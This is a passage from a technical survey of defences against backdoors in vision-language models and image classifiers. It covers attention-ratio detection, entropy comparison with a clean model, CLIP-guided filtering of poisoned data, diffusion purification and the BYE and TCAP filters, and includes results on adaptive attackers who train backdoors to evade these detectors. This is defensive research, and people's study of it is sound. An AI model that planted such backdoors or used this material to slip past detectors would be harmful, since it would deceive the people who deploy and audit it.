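$$d(s) = \sqrt{\sum_{k}\left(\frac{s_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2}$$

Zhang and colleagues call this a whitened distance. Dividing by $\sigma_k$ gives a small shift more weight if that head's ratio varies little on clean inputs. CleanSight flags the input if its distance exceeds the 99th percentile of the clean distances. Squaring makes unusually low ratios count as much as unusually high ones, so CleanSight can also flag an odd but harmless input.

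CleanSight then tries to repair the flagged input so that the model can still answer. From layer 13 onwards, it blocks every visual token that received more than 0.0001 of any head's attention in layer 12. This threshold is so low that a head spreading only 6% of its attention evenly over LLaVA's 576 visual tokens would give each one about 0.0001. The step may therefore remove much of the image. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model can still answer because earlier layers have already processed the image's content.

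The choice of tokens to remove matters, because removing a random 90% left the ASR at nearly 100%. Detection also matters. When Zhang and colleagues pruned every input, clean or not, a model with a patch backdoor scored 52.47 out of 100 on question answering. With detection it scored 62.63, close to the 62.89 it scored with no defence.

The main tests covered six attacks on four datasets, two with questions about images and two with captions. Four of the attacks were BadNet, Blend, WaNet and ISSBA, which hides an encoded message in each image. The other two, TrojVLM and VLOOD, target vision-language models and insert a phrase into an otherwise normal answer. Without a defence, ASR ranged from 92% to 100%. With CleanSight, it was zero in 15 of the 24 combinations of attack and dataset and at most 4.74% in the rest.

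Zhang and colleagues describe performance on clean inputs as almost unchanged, which holds for most combinations but not for the VLOOD attack. Under VLOOD, the score fell from 66.54 to 53.26 on OKVQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge, and from 104.16 to 85.91 on the Flickr8k captions. A false-alarm rate of 1% could not cause drops this large, so CleanSight probably pruned many clean inputs in these cases.

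Half of the 3,000 fine-tuning samples in these tests were poisoned, which is far more than most attackers could manage. With only 1% poisoned, or 30 samples, the method still caught at least 97% of triggered inputs. It reduced the attack success rate from 100% to zero for three attacks on Qwen3-VL, a newer family of models, at four sizes from 2 to 32 billion parameters.

Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how CleanSight works and trained the backdoor to avoid either detection or pruning. In nine tests, CleanSight caught at least 92% of the triggered inputs and held ASR to 7.4% or less. The researchers conclude that a backdoor can't fully conceal the shift in attention without destroying itself, but the results only partly support this. In six of the tests, the backdoor kept an ASR above 97% before the defence, and CleanSight still detected it. This shows that those attackers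 failed to hide the shift, not that hiding it is impossible.

### A clean model as the reference

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned version of LLaVA can also get the official LLaVA and some ordinary photographs. In *EntropyScan*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026) use these to judge the downloaded model as a whole. They argue that planting a backdoor disturbs the model's attention even on clean images, most clearly in the first layer of the language model.

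EntropyScan takes each head's weights on the visual tokens and rescales them so that they add up to one. This removes the balance between image and text, which CleanSight measures, and leaves only the way attention spreads over the image. The spread is then summarised by Tsallis entropy, a family of measures with an adjustable setting $q$:

$$H_q(p) = \frac{1}{q-1}\Big(1-\sum_j p_j^{\,q}\Big)$$

Here $p_j$ is the rescaled weight on visual token $j$. Ge and colleagues set $q=2$, which reduces the formula to one minus the sum of the squared weights. Attention spread evenly over 576 tokens gives 0.998. If one token receives half the attention and the others share the rest, the value is 0.75. Averaging over heads and generated tokens produces one number per photograph.

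The comparison with the official model has four steps:

1. Run the same 200 clean photographs through both models and compute the entropy for each photograph.
2. Express all the values in standard deviations from the official model's mean.
3. Measure how far each value lies, in either direction, from the official model's median.
4. Compute the probability that a random photograph lies farther out in the suspect model than in the official one.

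The last number is an AUROC over photographs. It would be 0.5 if the two models behaved identically, and EntropyScan flags the suspect model at 0.8 or above.

Ge and colleagues trained 96 backdoored models and 96 clean ones that differed only in whether their training data contained poison. EntropyScan flagged 97.3% of the backdoored models and none of the clean ones, with a reported F1 of 98.5% and AUC of 96.6%. A scan took 4.37 seconds per model on four graphics processors. It needed only forward passes, so the method is gradient-free, but it is not self-contained.

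The F1 column is a plain average of precision and recall, so another method that caught no backdoored models in one test still received 0.5. This barely affects EntropyScan's score, because its precision and recall are both high. The AUC figures are harder to interpret. EntropyScan caught 87.5% of the backdoored models without a false alarm in a test against one version of ShadowCast, an attack that makes nearly invisible changes across the image. An AUROC over models would therefore be at least 0.875, but the reported value is 0.852. The column may instead average the scores of individual models.

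The strongest result is that the detector flagged none of the clean models. Any fine-tuning changes a model, so a detector that reacted to fine-tuning alone would have flagged them too. But each clean model was trained with the same recipe as its backdoored counterpart. A clean model fine-tuned on medical scans, or with another method, might drift much farther from the official one. The 0.8 cut-off has no known false-alarm rate, because the official model only shows how entropy varies among photographs, not how it varies among models fine-tuned without a backdoor.

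A clean model doesn't help if the detector compares the wrong thing. Ge and colleagues gave the same official model to a method that clusters the models' internal representations of the images. The method caught only 9.4% of the models with one version of ShadowCast and none with the other.

Weaker backdoors were harder for EntropyScan to detect. When ShadowCast poisoned 4.28% of the training data, the attack succeeded 95.2% of the time and EntropyScan detected it with an AUC of 1. At 0.57%, the attack succeeded 48.8% of the time and the AUC fell to 0.836. When an attacker trained the model to look normal to EntropyScan, the AUC fell from 0.906 to 0.813 and the attack success rate fell from 80.9% to 70.3%. Ge and colleagues see a conflict between hiding the backdoor and keeping it effective, and these results support that, though a backdoor that works 70% of the time is still dangerous.

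### Conflicting evidence on entropy

The dissertation *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* reached nearly the opposite conclusion about attention on clean inputs. It found that clean and backdoored text classifiers built on BERT, an earlier language model, had similar average attention entropy, even when the attacker had trained some attention heads to focus on the trigger. It calls this measure an "unreliable index" for finding backdoors.

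Its other measurements suggest why. In the 1% of heads that concentrated most on the trigger, a trigger word received 89% of the attention in backdoored models and 21% in clean ones. On sentences without a trigger, the heads with the most concentrated attention gave the average word about 7% in both kinds of model. The backdoor changed the attention only when the trigger was present. CleanSight's results are compatible with this, because it examines the triggered input itself. EntropyScan examines only clean inputs, so it can work only if the backdoor leaves some trace on them.

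Differences between the models may explain part of the disagreement. In BERT, a backdoor links a word to a class within a single stream of text. In LLaVA, fine-tuning also affects how the language model processes hundreds of visual tokens, and Ge and colleagues believe the backdoor disturbs the connection between the two. The BERT experiments could not have revealed such a change.

Another likely reason is that the dissertation averaged over all heads, while EntropyScan uses only those in the first layer. Ge and colleagues found that the first layer separated the models best in 80 of 96 runs and that the signal faded quickly in deeper layers. Averaging over the whole network might have hidden the signal in their models too.

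The official model also makes small shifts easier to detect. The dissertation used 80 randomly chosen samples and attributed some of the shifts to differences between samples. EntropyScan uses the same 200 photographs for both models, so differences in content can't explain a gap between the models. It also counts shifts in either direction, whereas a defender looking only for concentrated attention would miss a backdoor that spreads attention out.

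Neither study changed these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unclear. On present evidence, clean-input entropy can be a useful sign of a backdoor in a vision-language model when the defender can compare the model with its official version. Without that comparison, a model's average entropy is much weaker evidence.

### CLIP as a check on labels

A defender without clean images may still be able to use a network that someone else trained. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, a public model trained on 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP can score how well an image matches each name in a list of classes, so it can classify images without training on the defender's task.

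Their defence cleans a training set for an ordinary image classifier. It computes two losses for each image $x$ with label $y$:

$$S^{\text{CLIP}} = -\log p_{\text{CLIP}}(y\mid x), \qquad S^{\text{model}} = -\log p_{\text{model}}(y\mid x)$$

The first loss is high when CLIP gives the label a low probability, as it should for a triggered image of a cat that the attacker has labelled "aeroplane". This loss can expose any attack that uses wrong labels, even one that leaves the images untouched, but it doesn't help against the original SIG attack, where the labels are correct. For such cases the defence uses the second loss, which comes from the suspect classifier after five passes through the data. Triggered images have unusually low losses because the classifier learns the link between trigger and label quickly.

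The defence then ranks the samples by each loss. By default, it treats a sample as clean if its CLIP loss is not in the highest 20% and its model loss is not in the lowest 20%. It treats a sample as triggered if its CLIP loss is in the highest 10% or its model loss is in the lowest 10%. It therefore treats at least 10% of the data as triggered, even if none of it is poisoned. CLIP ranks the samples but does not provide a normal range that would let the defender conclude that a dataset is clean.

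Mistakes in the split do limited harm because the defence retrains on the suspect samples instead of simply deleting them. It continues training the classifier on the clean group, and for the suspect images it trains the classifier away from the given labels and towards CLIP's predictions. Across 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.2% to 0.2%, while clean accuracy rose from 91.7% to 93.2%. Splitting and retraining together took less than three minutes after the initial training.

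Xu and colleagues tested how the defence performs when CLIP classifies images poorly. They added noise to CLIP's outputs until its accuracy fell to 11.6% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 7.5% on TinyImageNet, which has 200. The defence still held ASR to 5% or less. Both accuracies are well above chance, so CLIP's ranking still carried information.

SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street, was a harder case. CLIP's accuracy on its ten classes was 13.4%, barely better than guessing. The BPP attack, which slightly reduces the number of colours in the image, kept an ASR of 100%. The ASRs of two other attacks on the same data fell to 0.1% and 8.6% because the suspect model's own losses were enough to detect them. The outside network therefore needs to be better than chance on the defender's task, at least for attacks that the second loss misses.

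CLIP may also contain a backdoor. Xu and colleagues tested three backdoored versions: one with a different trigger from the victim model's, one with the same trigger but another target class, and one with the same trigger and target. In every case both triggers had an ASR of 0.6% or less after the defence. But all three tests used BadNet patches, which can be detected from the suspect model's own losses. The tests don't show what would happen if a backdoored CLIP classed the wrong labels as correct in an attack that could be detected only with CLIP.

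### Redrawing images with a diffusion model

Like Februus, purification methods alter every input to destroy any trigger, so they need no cut-off for deciding which inputs are suspicious. A diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic pictures step by step, then repairs the altered image. The defender doesn't have to supply clean images, but still relies on the ones used to train the diffusion model.

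ZIP, from *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification* (2023), first damages the image with a simple operation such as blurring. A diffusion model then generates a sharp picture, guided by the damaged version so that the main content stays the same. The defender doesn't need access to the suspect model's internals or knowledge of the trigger.

Yang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *SampDetox*, vary the amount of damage. They applied ten attacks to images from CIFAR-10 and compared how visible each trigger was with how much random noise it could survive. Faint triggers broke down under light noise. The triggers that survived were easy to see, which suggested that a defender could locate them and treat them separately. Both stages of SampDetox add noise according to the standard formula for diffusion models:

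$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,z$$

Here $x_0$ is the original image, $z$ is random noise, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from near one towards zero as the number of steps $t$ grows. The first stage adds a little noise everywhere and removes it with the diffusion model. SampDetox then compares the result with the original. The diffusion model should restore ordinary regions almost unchanged, but not a visible trigger, because it has never learned to generate one. The second stage adds heavy noise where the two images differ and repairs the image again.

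Later tests found large gaps in both methods. *Lite-BD* (2026) applied them to CIFAR-10 classifiers, and Zhang and colleagues applied them to LLaVA with VQAv2, a set of questions about everyday photographs. The ASR was 99.9% or higher before any defence. The table gives the ASR after defence, in per cent.

| Trigger | ZIP, CIFAR-10 | SampDetox, CIFAR-10 | ZIP, LLaVA | SampDetox, LLaVA | CleanSight, LLaVA |
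|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet patch | 100 | 98.8 | 80.5 | 94.5 | 0 |
| Blend | 6.4 | 6.3 | 84.8 | 98.8 | 0 |
| WaNet | 5.4 | 5.4 | 7.0 | 95.3 | 0 |

On CIFAR-10, both purifiers worked against the global triggers and failed against the patch, the reverse of SentiNet's pattern. *BDFirewall* (2025) attributes ZIP's failures to treating every trigger the same way. A blur strong enough to destroy a solid patch would also destroy much of the picture. SampDetox should avoid this problem unless the diffusion model restores the patch so faithfully in the first stage that the comparison cannot locate it.

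The results for LLaVA are worse, except for ZIP against WaNet. Zhang and colleagues argue that backdoors in vision-language models depend more on attention than on exact pixels, so a damaged trigger can still work. *BadToken* (2025) tested ZIP on a backdoored LLaVA that writes captions and also found that patch triggers largely survived purification. ZIP worked better on InstructBLIP, another vision-language model, where it reduced the ASR to 28.3% for a patch trigger and 19.6% for Blend.

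Purification also affects clean images. In the *Lite-BD* test with the patch backdoor, clean accuracy fell from 95.0% to 88.6% with ZIP and to 76.3% with SampDetox. By contrast, CleanSight and STRIP leave unflagged inputs unchanged.

### Small, contaminated and mismatched references

The number of clean samples a defender needs depends on what the detector estimates from them. EntropyScan compares two models over a whole set of photographs, so no single photograph matters much. Its AUC against ShadowCast was 0.868 with 100 photographs and 0.884 with 1,000.

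CleanSight estimates a mean and a standard deviation for each of 96 ratios, and the 99th percentile of the distances. With only ten clean samples, that percentile is practically the largest of ten distances. Those distances also tend to be too small, because the same ten samples determine the means and standard deviations, so new clean inputs look more unusual than they are. Zhang and colleagues found a false alarm rate of just under 20% with about ten samples, while detection of triggered inputs stayed near 100%. Even with 200 samples, the false alarm rate reached 8% in some of their tests, although the threshold was set for 1%.

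Contamination has the opposite effect, because it makes attacks look normal. Suppose three of CleanSight's 200 reference samples contain the trigger and have the three largest distances. The 99th percentile then falls at about the distance of a triggered input, so many attacks will pass. The triggered samples also increase the standard deviations, which shrinks the distance of every later attack. If 10% of a customer's data is poisoned, a random sample of 200 will contain about 20 triggered inputs, so an unchecked sample of the suspect data can't serve as a clean reference for this method.

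Repairing a model seems to tolerate contamination better. Methods that retrain or prune a backdoored model commonly assume a certified clean set of about 5% of the training data, as *Backdoor Defense via Test Time Detecting and Repairing* (2024) notes before studying repair with partly poisoned data. Xu and colleagues tested four such methods with 5% truly clean data and with the roughly 70% of the training set that their CLIP-based split had labelled clean. The larger set gave a lower average ASR for three of the four methods. With Mode Connectivity Repair, ASR fell from 55.0% to 8.1%, but with I-BAU it rose from 17.3% to 23.3%. They attribute the gains to the amount of data, which apparently outweighed the few poisoned samples that the split had missed.

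There is less evidence on references from another domain. Ge and colleagues replaced their photographs with two other collections and found little change, but all three consist of everyday scenes, so the tests don't cover other kinds of image. CleanSight may be more sensitive to such changes, because its ratio depends on the question as well as the image. A long question has more tokens to attract attention than a short request for a caption, so a range measured on one task may not suit another.

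In purification, the mismatch can damage the input itself. *Mask and Restore* (2023) tested DiffPure, an earlier diffusion-based purifier, and found that accuracy on clean images was low and many triggers survived. The paper suggests that accuracy was low because the diffusion model altered image details, which matters most in face recognition, where small features distinguish one person from another.

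## Detecting poisoned samples by the entropy of the model's own attention

A clean reference can be too small, contaminated or drawn from the wrong domain. BYE, short for "Believe Your Eyes", avoids these problems by using no reference. It compares the samples in a suspect training set with one another and looks for a group on which the model's attention is unusually concentrated. Rong and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS 2025 as a filter that a fine-tuning service could run before releasing a customer's model.

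### Attention collapse

Rong and colleagues started by plotting heatmaps of attention in LLaVA-1.5 after it was fine-tuned on data with the black square. Each heatmap showed how much attention the first generated token gave to each of the 576 visual tokens in one layer. On a clean image, the attention covered the parts relevant to the question and changed little between layers. On an image with the square, it shifted towards the square from layer to layer, eventually leaving little for the rest of the image, which they call attention collapse. Some layers showed the collapse much more clearly than others, so BYE later has to choose among them.

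Studies that Rong and colleagues cite found that vision-language models usually attend to the relevant part of an image, even when they answer wrongly. In a poisoned sample, the relevant part is the square, because only the square predicts the answer "Backdoor Attack!". The model's attention may therefore collapse simply because the square is very small. If so, a harmless question about a small detail could produce a similar pattern.

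In *PurMM* (2026), Jiang, Liang and colleagues examined the same two models as the BYE study, with the same square trigger. They found that the shallow layers treated clean and triggered images alike, and that attention moved to the trigger in the deeper layers. They suggest that this division lets a backdoored model keep its accuracy on clean images, because early processing stays intact. The two studies share an author, so these findings are not fully independent confirmation.

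The PurMM defence sets the visual tokens with unusually high attention to zero and runs the model again. On LLaVA with ScienceQA, this lowered the attack success rate from 99.55% to 0.84% and raised accuracy on triggered questions from 0.35% to 83.94%. Zeroing a random fifth of the tokens left the attack success rate at 99.21%, so the high-attention tokens must have covered the trigger square quite well.

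Zeroing a token also erases any part of the trigger it carried. The PurMM result therefore shows that attention can be used to locate the trigger, but not that the backdoor works through attention. Zhang and colleagues left the trigger in the image and only evened out the attention, so their experiment is better evidence that the backdoor works this way.

### From an attention map to a single number

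BYE first fine-tunes the model on the whole suspect set, including any poisoned samples. The detector needs a model that has learned the backdoor, because attention is unlikely to concentrate on the trigger square before the model has learned to respond to it. Rong and colleagues made three passes through the data with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

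The fine-tuned model then processes every training sample once. BYE takes each layer's head-averaged map $\hat{A}^{(l)}$ of attention to the $T$ visual tokens and summarises it by its Shannon entropy:

$$H^{(l)}(x,q) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat{A}^{(l)}_t(x,q)\,\log \hat{A}^{(l)}_t(x,q)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $q$ is the question and $\hat{A}^{(l)}_t$ is the attention weight on visual token $t$. Entropy is highest when attention is spread evenly across the visual tokens, and it falls as attention concentrates on fewer of them.

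LLaVA's 576 tokens make the scale easy to work out. If every token receives 1/576 of the attention, the entropy is $\ln 576$, or about 6.36. Now suppose that four tokens covering a trigger share 90% of the attention equally and the other 572 share the remaining 10%. The entropy is then

$$-4(0.225)\ln(0.225) \;-\; 572\Big(\frac{0.1}{572}\Big)\ln\Big(\frac{0.1}{572}\Big) \approx 1.34 + 0.87 = 2.21.$$

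The remaining 10% of the attention supplies more than a third of the total, because it is spread over so many tokens. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives the number of tokens that would have the same entropy if they shared the attention evenly, which is easier to picture:

| Share of attention on the four tokens | Entropy | Equivalent number of evenly attended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (even attention) | 6.36 | 576 |
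| 10% | 6.18 | 482 |
| 50% | 4.56 | 96 |
| 90% | 2.21 | 9 |
| 100% | 1.39 | 4 |

The entropy barely changes until the trigger attracts a substantial share of the attention. It also does not depend on where the attention falls, so BYE can detect a square trigger in any position but cannot distinguish a trigger from a small detail needed to answer the question. For example, one ScienceQA question requires identifying the highlighted country on a map, and attention on a few cells would be appropriate for that task.

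Averaging over heads weakens the signal further. Suppose one of 32 heads gives all its image attention to the four trigger tokens and the other 31 spread theirs evenly. The entropy of the averaged map is about 6.32, almost the same as with no trigger. If half the heads do this, it falls to about 4.54. BYE therefore depends on many heads in a layer collapsing together, whereas CleanSight scores each head separately and could detect a change in only a few.

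The formula also leaves a detail open. The first generated token attends to the instructions and the question as well as the image, so its weights on the image add up to less than one. Rong and colleagues describe the attention distribution as normalised, but their equations contain no rescaling step, and Liu and colleagues write the same entropy without one. If the image receives a total share $\alpha$, spread evenly over $n$ tokens, the entropy without rescaling is

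$$H = \alpha \ln\frac{n}{\alpha}.$$

Computing entropy without rescaling the image's attention to sum to one can reverse the order of clean and triggered samples. For example, suppose a clean image receives 10% of the attention, spread evenly over all 576 image tokens, while a triggered image receives 60%, spread evenly over only four tokens. Without rescaling, the clean image has an entropy of 0.87 and the triggered one 1.14, so a filter that removes low-entropy samples would remove the clean one. With rescaling, the values are 6.36 and 1.39, so the triggered image has the lower entropy, as the filter requires. The example is plausible because Zhang and colleagues found that triggers raise the image's share of attention.

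Rong and colleagues probably rescaled. They also tested a fixed cut-off of 4.5, and without rescaling an image could exceed 4.5 only if it received about two thirds of all the attention. Clean images normally receive far less than that, at least in the middle layers.

### Choosing layers and splitting the samples

Each sample now has one entropy value per layer. In a useful layer, the values for the whole training set should form two humps, a large one for clean samples and a smaller, lower one for poisoned samples. BYE fits a mixture of two normal curves to each layer's values:

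$$p(h) = \pi_1\,\mathcal{N}(h;\,\mu_1,\sigma_1^2) + \pi_2\,\mathcal{N}(h;\,\mu_2,\sigma_2^2)$$

Here $p(h)$ is the density of samples with entropy $h$ in that layer. The two curves have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and $\pi_k$ is the share of samples that curve $k$ accounts for. A mixture of this kind fits two curves to any set of numbers, including a single hump, so BYE checks how far apart they are. Rong and colleagues call this measure the Bimodal Separation Index:

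$$\mathrm{BSI}^{(l)} = \frac{|\mu_1-\mu_2|}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}$$

BYE keeps the layers with an index of at least 2.0. For example, if two curves have standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4, the denominator is 0.5. Means of 5.6 and 4.4 then give an index of 2.4, so BYE keeps the layer. If the means are 5.6 and 5.0, the index is 1.2 and BYE discards it. The index does not use $\pi_k$, so a layer with a tenth of the samples under one curve gets the same index as a layer with half of them there, given the same means and standard deviations.

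BYE then averages each sample's entropy over the set $S$ of selected layers:

$$\bar{H} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{l\in S} H^{(l)}$$

Averaging the entropy across layers reduces the effect of a chance dip in one layer. If BYE selects ten layers and a clean sample's entropy is two units too low in one of them, its average falls by only 0.2. A sample whose attention collapses in all ten, lowering the entropy by two units in each, has an average that falls by the full two units.

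Finally, BYE fits two normal curves to these averages, discards every sample that belongs to the lower curve and fine-tunes the model on the rest. It is unclear whether BYE truly needs no labels, since Rong and colleagues chose 2.0 partly by testing on data they had poisoned.

### Results on four datasets

Rong and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2.5-8B, another open vision-language model. Besides ScienceQA, they used IconQA (questions about abstract diagrams), Flickr30k (everyday photographs with captions) and RSVQA (questions about satellite images). Every test used the black-square attack at a poisoning rate of 10%.

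The table compares BYE with no defence, with deleting a random 20% of the training set, and with ZIP, the diffusion-based purifier. Each cell gives performance on clean inputs, followed by ASR. Clean performance is accuracy in per cent, except for Flickr30k, where it is CIDEr, a score for how closely a caption matches captions written by people.

| Model and data | No defence | Random deletion | ZIP | BYE |
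|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 91.72 / 97.32 | 89.54 / 97.12 | 79.97 / 66.48 | 89.64 / 0.05 |
| LLaVA, IconQA | 80.51 / 87.85 | 81.00 / 81.82 | 77.60 / 67.97 | 83.39 / 0.00 |
| LLaVA, Flickr30k | 71.03 / 82.80 | 67.62 / 81.50 | 36.88 / 6.60 | 70.62 / 1.40 |
| LLaVA, RSVQA | 72.01 / 99.90 | 72.38 / 99.72 | 62.57 / 5.78 | 72.81 / 0.00 |
| InternVL, ScienceQA | 91.47 / 97.12 | 91.91 / 93.41 | 70.50 / 73.47 | 92.07 / 8.97 |
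| InternVL, IconQA | 89.96 / 92.13 | 89.47 / 92.63 | 86.89 / 75.77 | 89.98 / 6.87 |
| InternVL, Flickr30k | 48.55 / 76.60 | 47.76 / 76.20 | 29.62 / 34.00 | 47.17 / 12.40 |
| InternVL, RSVQA | 65.21 / 99.76 | 65.43 / 98.34 | 54.44 / 10.31 | 66.09 / 7.18 |

BYE had the lowest ASR in every row. On LLaVA with ScienceQA, only one of the 2,017 triggered test images still produced the attacker's phrase. ZIP sometimes reduced ASR substantially, but it severely damaged clean inputs and nearly halved the caption score on LLaVA.

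The comparison rather favours BYE, because neither of the other defences searches a training set for poisoned samples. Random deletion had little chance of working, and ZIP leaves the backdoor in the model. A filter based on something other than attention would have been a harder test.

Clean accuracy on LLaVA with ScienceQA fell by about two points. Lost training data is very unlikely to be the cause, because the published precision and recall imply that BYE discarded only about seven clean samples out of nearly 5,600. On IconQA, accuracy rose by almost three points. Changes of this size may be variation between training runs. Jiang and colleagues reported 97.92% clean accuracy for an undefended InternVL on ScienceQA, over six points more than Rong and colleagues found with the same model, trigger and poisoning rate.

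### Layer selection and clustering

Including every layer would make the filter far less precise. Rong and colleagues varied the minimum separation index and measured how well BYE found the poisoned samples. The scores at a minimum of 2.0 match their main result for LLaVA on ScienceQA.

| Minimum index | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all layers) | 48.1 | 95.2 | 63.9 |
| 0.5 | 67.8 | 94.5 | 79.0 |
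| 1.0 | 96.9 | 90.7 | 93.7 |
| 1.5 | 97.8 | 90.8 | 94.2 |
| 2.0 | 98.8 | 94.7 | 96.7 |
| 2.5 | 96.7 | 95.7 | 96.2 |
| 3.0 | no layer qualified | | |

With all layers included, BYE found about as many poisoned samples as it did at 2.0, but more than half of the samples it flagged were clean. On a set the size of ScienceQA, this would discard roughly 640 clean samples. The layers with a low index evidently add noise that pushes clean samples into the lower group.

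The exact threshold matters little between 1.0 and 2.5, which helps a defender who can't tune it. But the best layer's index was below 3.0, not far above the threshold of 2.0. On data where the two humps overlap somewhat more, no layer might qualify, and BYE would have no layers to average.

The second ablation replaced the final mixture with two simpler ways of splitting the samples. K-means finds two centres and assigns each sample to the nearer one. The fixed cut-off splits the samples at an entropy of 4.5, equivalent to even attention over 90 tokens. The table gives the F1 scores.

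| Model | Method | ScienceQA | IconQA | Flickr30k | RSVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Fixed cut-off | 71.52 | 32.07 | 72.06 | 28.99 |
| LLaVA | K-means | 96.71 | 90.26 | 87.33 | 99.35 |
| LLaVA | Two normal curves | 96.71 | 92.65 | 87.38 | 99.60 |
| InternVL | Fixed cut-off | 56.92 | 58.56 | 26.58 | 51.48 |
| InternVL | K-means | 95.28 | 94.83 | 85.01 | 99.50 |
| InternVL | Two normal curves | 95.08 | 94.79 | 88.34 | 99.45 |

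K-means did almost as well as the mixture. Rong and colleagues attribute this to the wide gap between the groups, which makes them easy for any reasonable method to separate. They kept the mixture because they expect it to cope better with skewed data or a low poisoning rate, but this comparison tested only a 10% rate.

The fixed cut-off of 4.5 did badly even where the groups were easiest to separate. On satellite images with LLaVA, its F1 was 28.99, against 99.60 for the mixture, so a different cut-off would have separated the groups almost perfectly. Normal entropy evidently depends on the model and the kind of image, so a cut-off from one task can fail on another. When Rong and colleagues combined the fixed cut-off with using all layers, detection was worse than with either change alone.

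### Why recall does not predict the remaining attacks

Of the two models, the one where the filter missed fewer poisoned samples was left with the stronger backdoor, the opposite of what one would expect. The counts of missed samples below follow from the published recall and a poisoning rate of 10%, and the other figures are percentages.

| Model and data | ASR before | Precision | Recall | Poisoned samples missed | ASR after |
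|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 97.32 | 98.82 | 94.69 | 33 | 0.05 |
| LLaVA, IconQA | 87.85 | 99.87 | 86.40 | 136 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA, Flickr30k | 82.80 | 95.82 | 80.30 | 197 | 1.40 |
| LLaVA, RSVQA | 99.90 | 99.80 | 99.40 | 6 | 0.00 |
| InternVL, ScienceQA | 97.12 | 92.40 | 97.91 | 13 | 8.97 |
| InternVL, IconQA | 92.13 | 98.91 | 91.00 | 90 | 6.87 |
| InternVL, Flickr30k | 76.60 | 95.74 | 82.00 | 180 | 12.40 |
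| InternVL, RSVQA | 99.76 | 99.11 | 99.80 | 2 | 7.18 |

BYE's recall was higher on InternVL than on LLaVA for all four datasets, but so was the remaining attack success rate (ASR). With InternVL on RSVQA, BYE missed about two poisoned samples, and the model still output the attacker's phrase on roughly 700 of 10,004 triggered test images. With LLaVA on Flickr30k, BYE missed nearly 200 poisoned samples, but the model output the phrase on only 14 of 1,000 triggered test images.

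One plausible explanation for LLaVA's low ASR on Flickr30k is that the poisoned samples that detection missed made up only about 2% of the remaining data, which may be too few to plant a patch backdoor. In *BackdoorVLM*, a patch trigger failed at a 1% poisoning rate and worked at 5%.

The missed samples may also have contributed little to the backdoor. In the table, recall is close to the original ASR in nearly every row, with 86.40 and 87.85 for LLaVA on IconQA, for example, and 99.80 and 99.76 for InternVL on RSVQA. BYE seems to find about the same share of triggered images as the backdoor works on. That would make sense if attention collapses only when the model responds to the square. The model might not respond to a black square in the middle of a dark photograph, for example, so its attention would stay normal and it would learn little about the trigger from that image. However, recall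 is measured on training images and ASR on test images, so the similar rates don't prove that the individual failures have the same cause.

Neither explanation accounts for InternVL. It would have to learn a backdoor that works 7% of the time from two samples among about 9,000, which is hard to believe, although a large model can sometimes memorise a rare example. InternVL can also lose a backdoor after imperfect filtering. Liu and colleagues used their own detector to remove about 97% of the samples with a blended picture, and retraining brought InternVL's ASR on ScienceQA down to 0.15%.

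A more likely explanation is the starting point of the second round of training. Rong and colleagues write that they "re-finetuned" the model on the filtered data, but do not say whether they started from the original weights or the backdoored ones. If they started from the backdoored weights, some of the ASR could be left over from the first round. InternVL's learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights, was a fifth of LLaVA's, so further training would then have erased less of the backdoor in InternVL, which fits the pattern in the table.

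Rong and colleagues do not discuss the difference, and their experiments don't show what causes it. One control would be to fine-tune InternVL from its original weights on only the clean samples, then test it with triggered images. If ASR stayed near 7%, the problem would be how they counted successes. If it fell to zero, they could add back the two missed samples to see whether those were responsible. Even without this test, a provider can discard the first fine-tuned model after filtering and start again from the weights it had before receiving the customer's data.

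### Attention collapse in newer models

Liu and colleagues reran BYE on ScienceQA with a patch trigger and three models. Its F1 was 97.87 on InternVL2.5, slightly better than the original result, so they evidently implemented the method correctly. F1 fell to 6.71 on LLaVA-NeXT and 25.05 on Qwen3-VL, both newer than LLaVA-1.5. They conclude that attention in recent models does not necessarily collapse locally when the input contains a patch.

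The precision and recall behind these scores suggest that BYE failed differently on the two models. On LLaVA-NeXT, precision was 6.14% and recall 7.40%. Flagging samples at random would have been more precise, since 10% of the data was poisoned. The low-entropy group was largely unrelated to the trigger, which supports Liu and colleagues' conclusion.

On Qwen3-VL, recall was 99.87% but precision was only 14.53%. BYE therefore put almost every triggered sample in the low-entropy group, along with about two thirds of the clean ones. Attention may still have collapsed on the triggered images, but either attention on clean images was often just as concentrated or the mixture split the samples at the wrong entropy. A histogram of the entropies would distinguish these cases. Only a wrong split would be easy to fix, by choosing a better way to separate the samples.

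Other attention measures may still work on such models. CleanSight's ratio of image to question attention, which BYE ignores, was effective on Qwen3-VL.

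## Detecting poisoned samples by how attention is divided among instructions, image and question

BYE measures how attention spreads within the image, but not how much the image receives in total. Tri-Component Attention Profiling (TCAP) instead adds up the attention that each head gives to the system instructions, the image and the user's question, regardless of where in the image it falls. Liu and colleagues presented TCAP at ICML 2026 as a filter for the same setting as BYE. They wanted a signal that would also work for triggers in the text or spread over the whole image, where attention has no small region to collapse onto.

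For head $h$ in layer $l$, TCAP takes the weight $a_i^{l,h}$ that the first generated token gives to each earlier token $i$ and sums the weights within each component $S_c$:

$$\alpha_c^{l,h} = \sum_{i\in S_c} a_i^{l,h}, \qquad c\in\{\text{instructions},\ \text{image},\ \text{question}\}$$

The image component is the visual tokens, and the question component is the words the user typed. Everything else counts as instructions, including the markers that open and close each turn, so some instruction tokens come after the image and the question. A head's three attention shares add up to one, so it can attend more to one component only by attending less to another.

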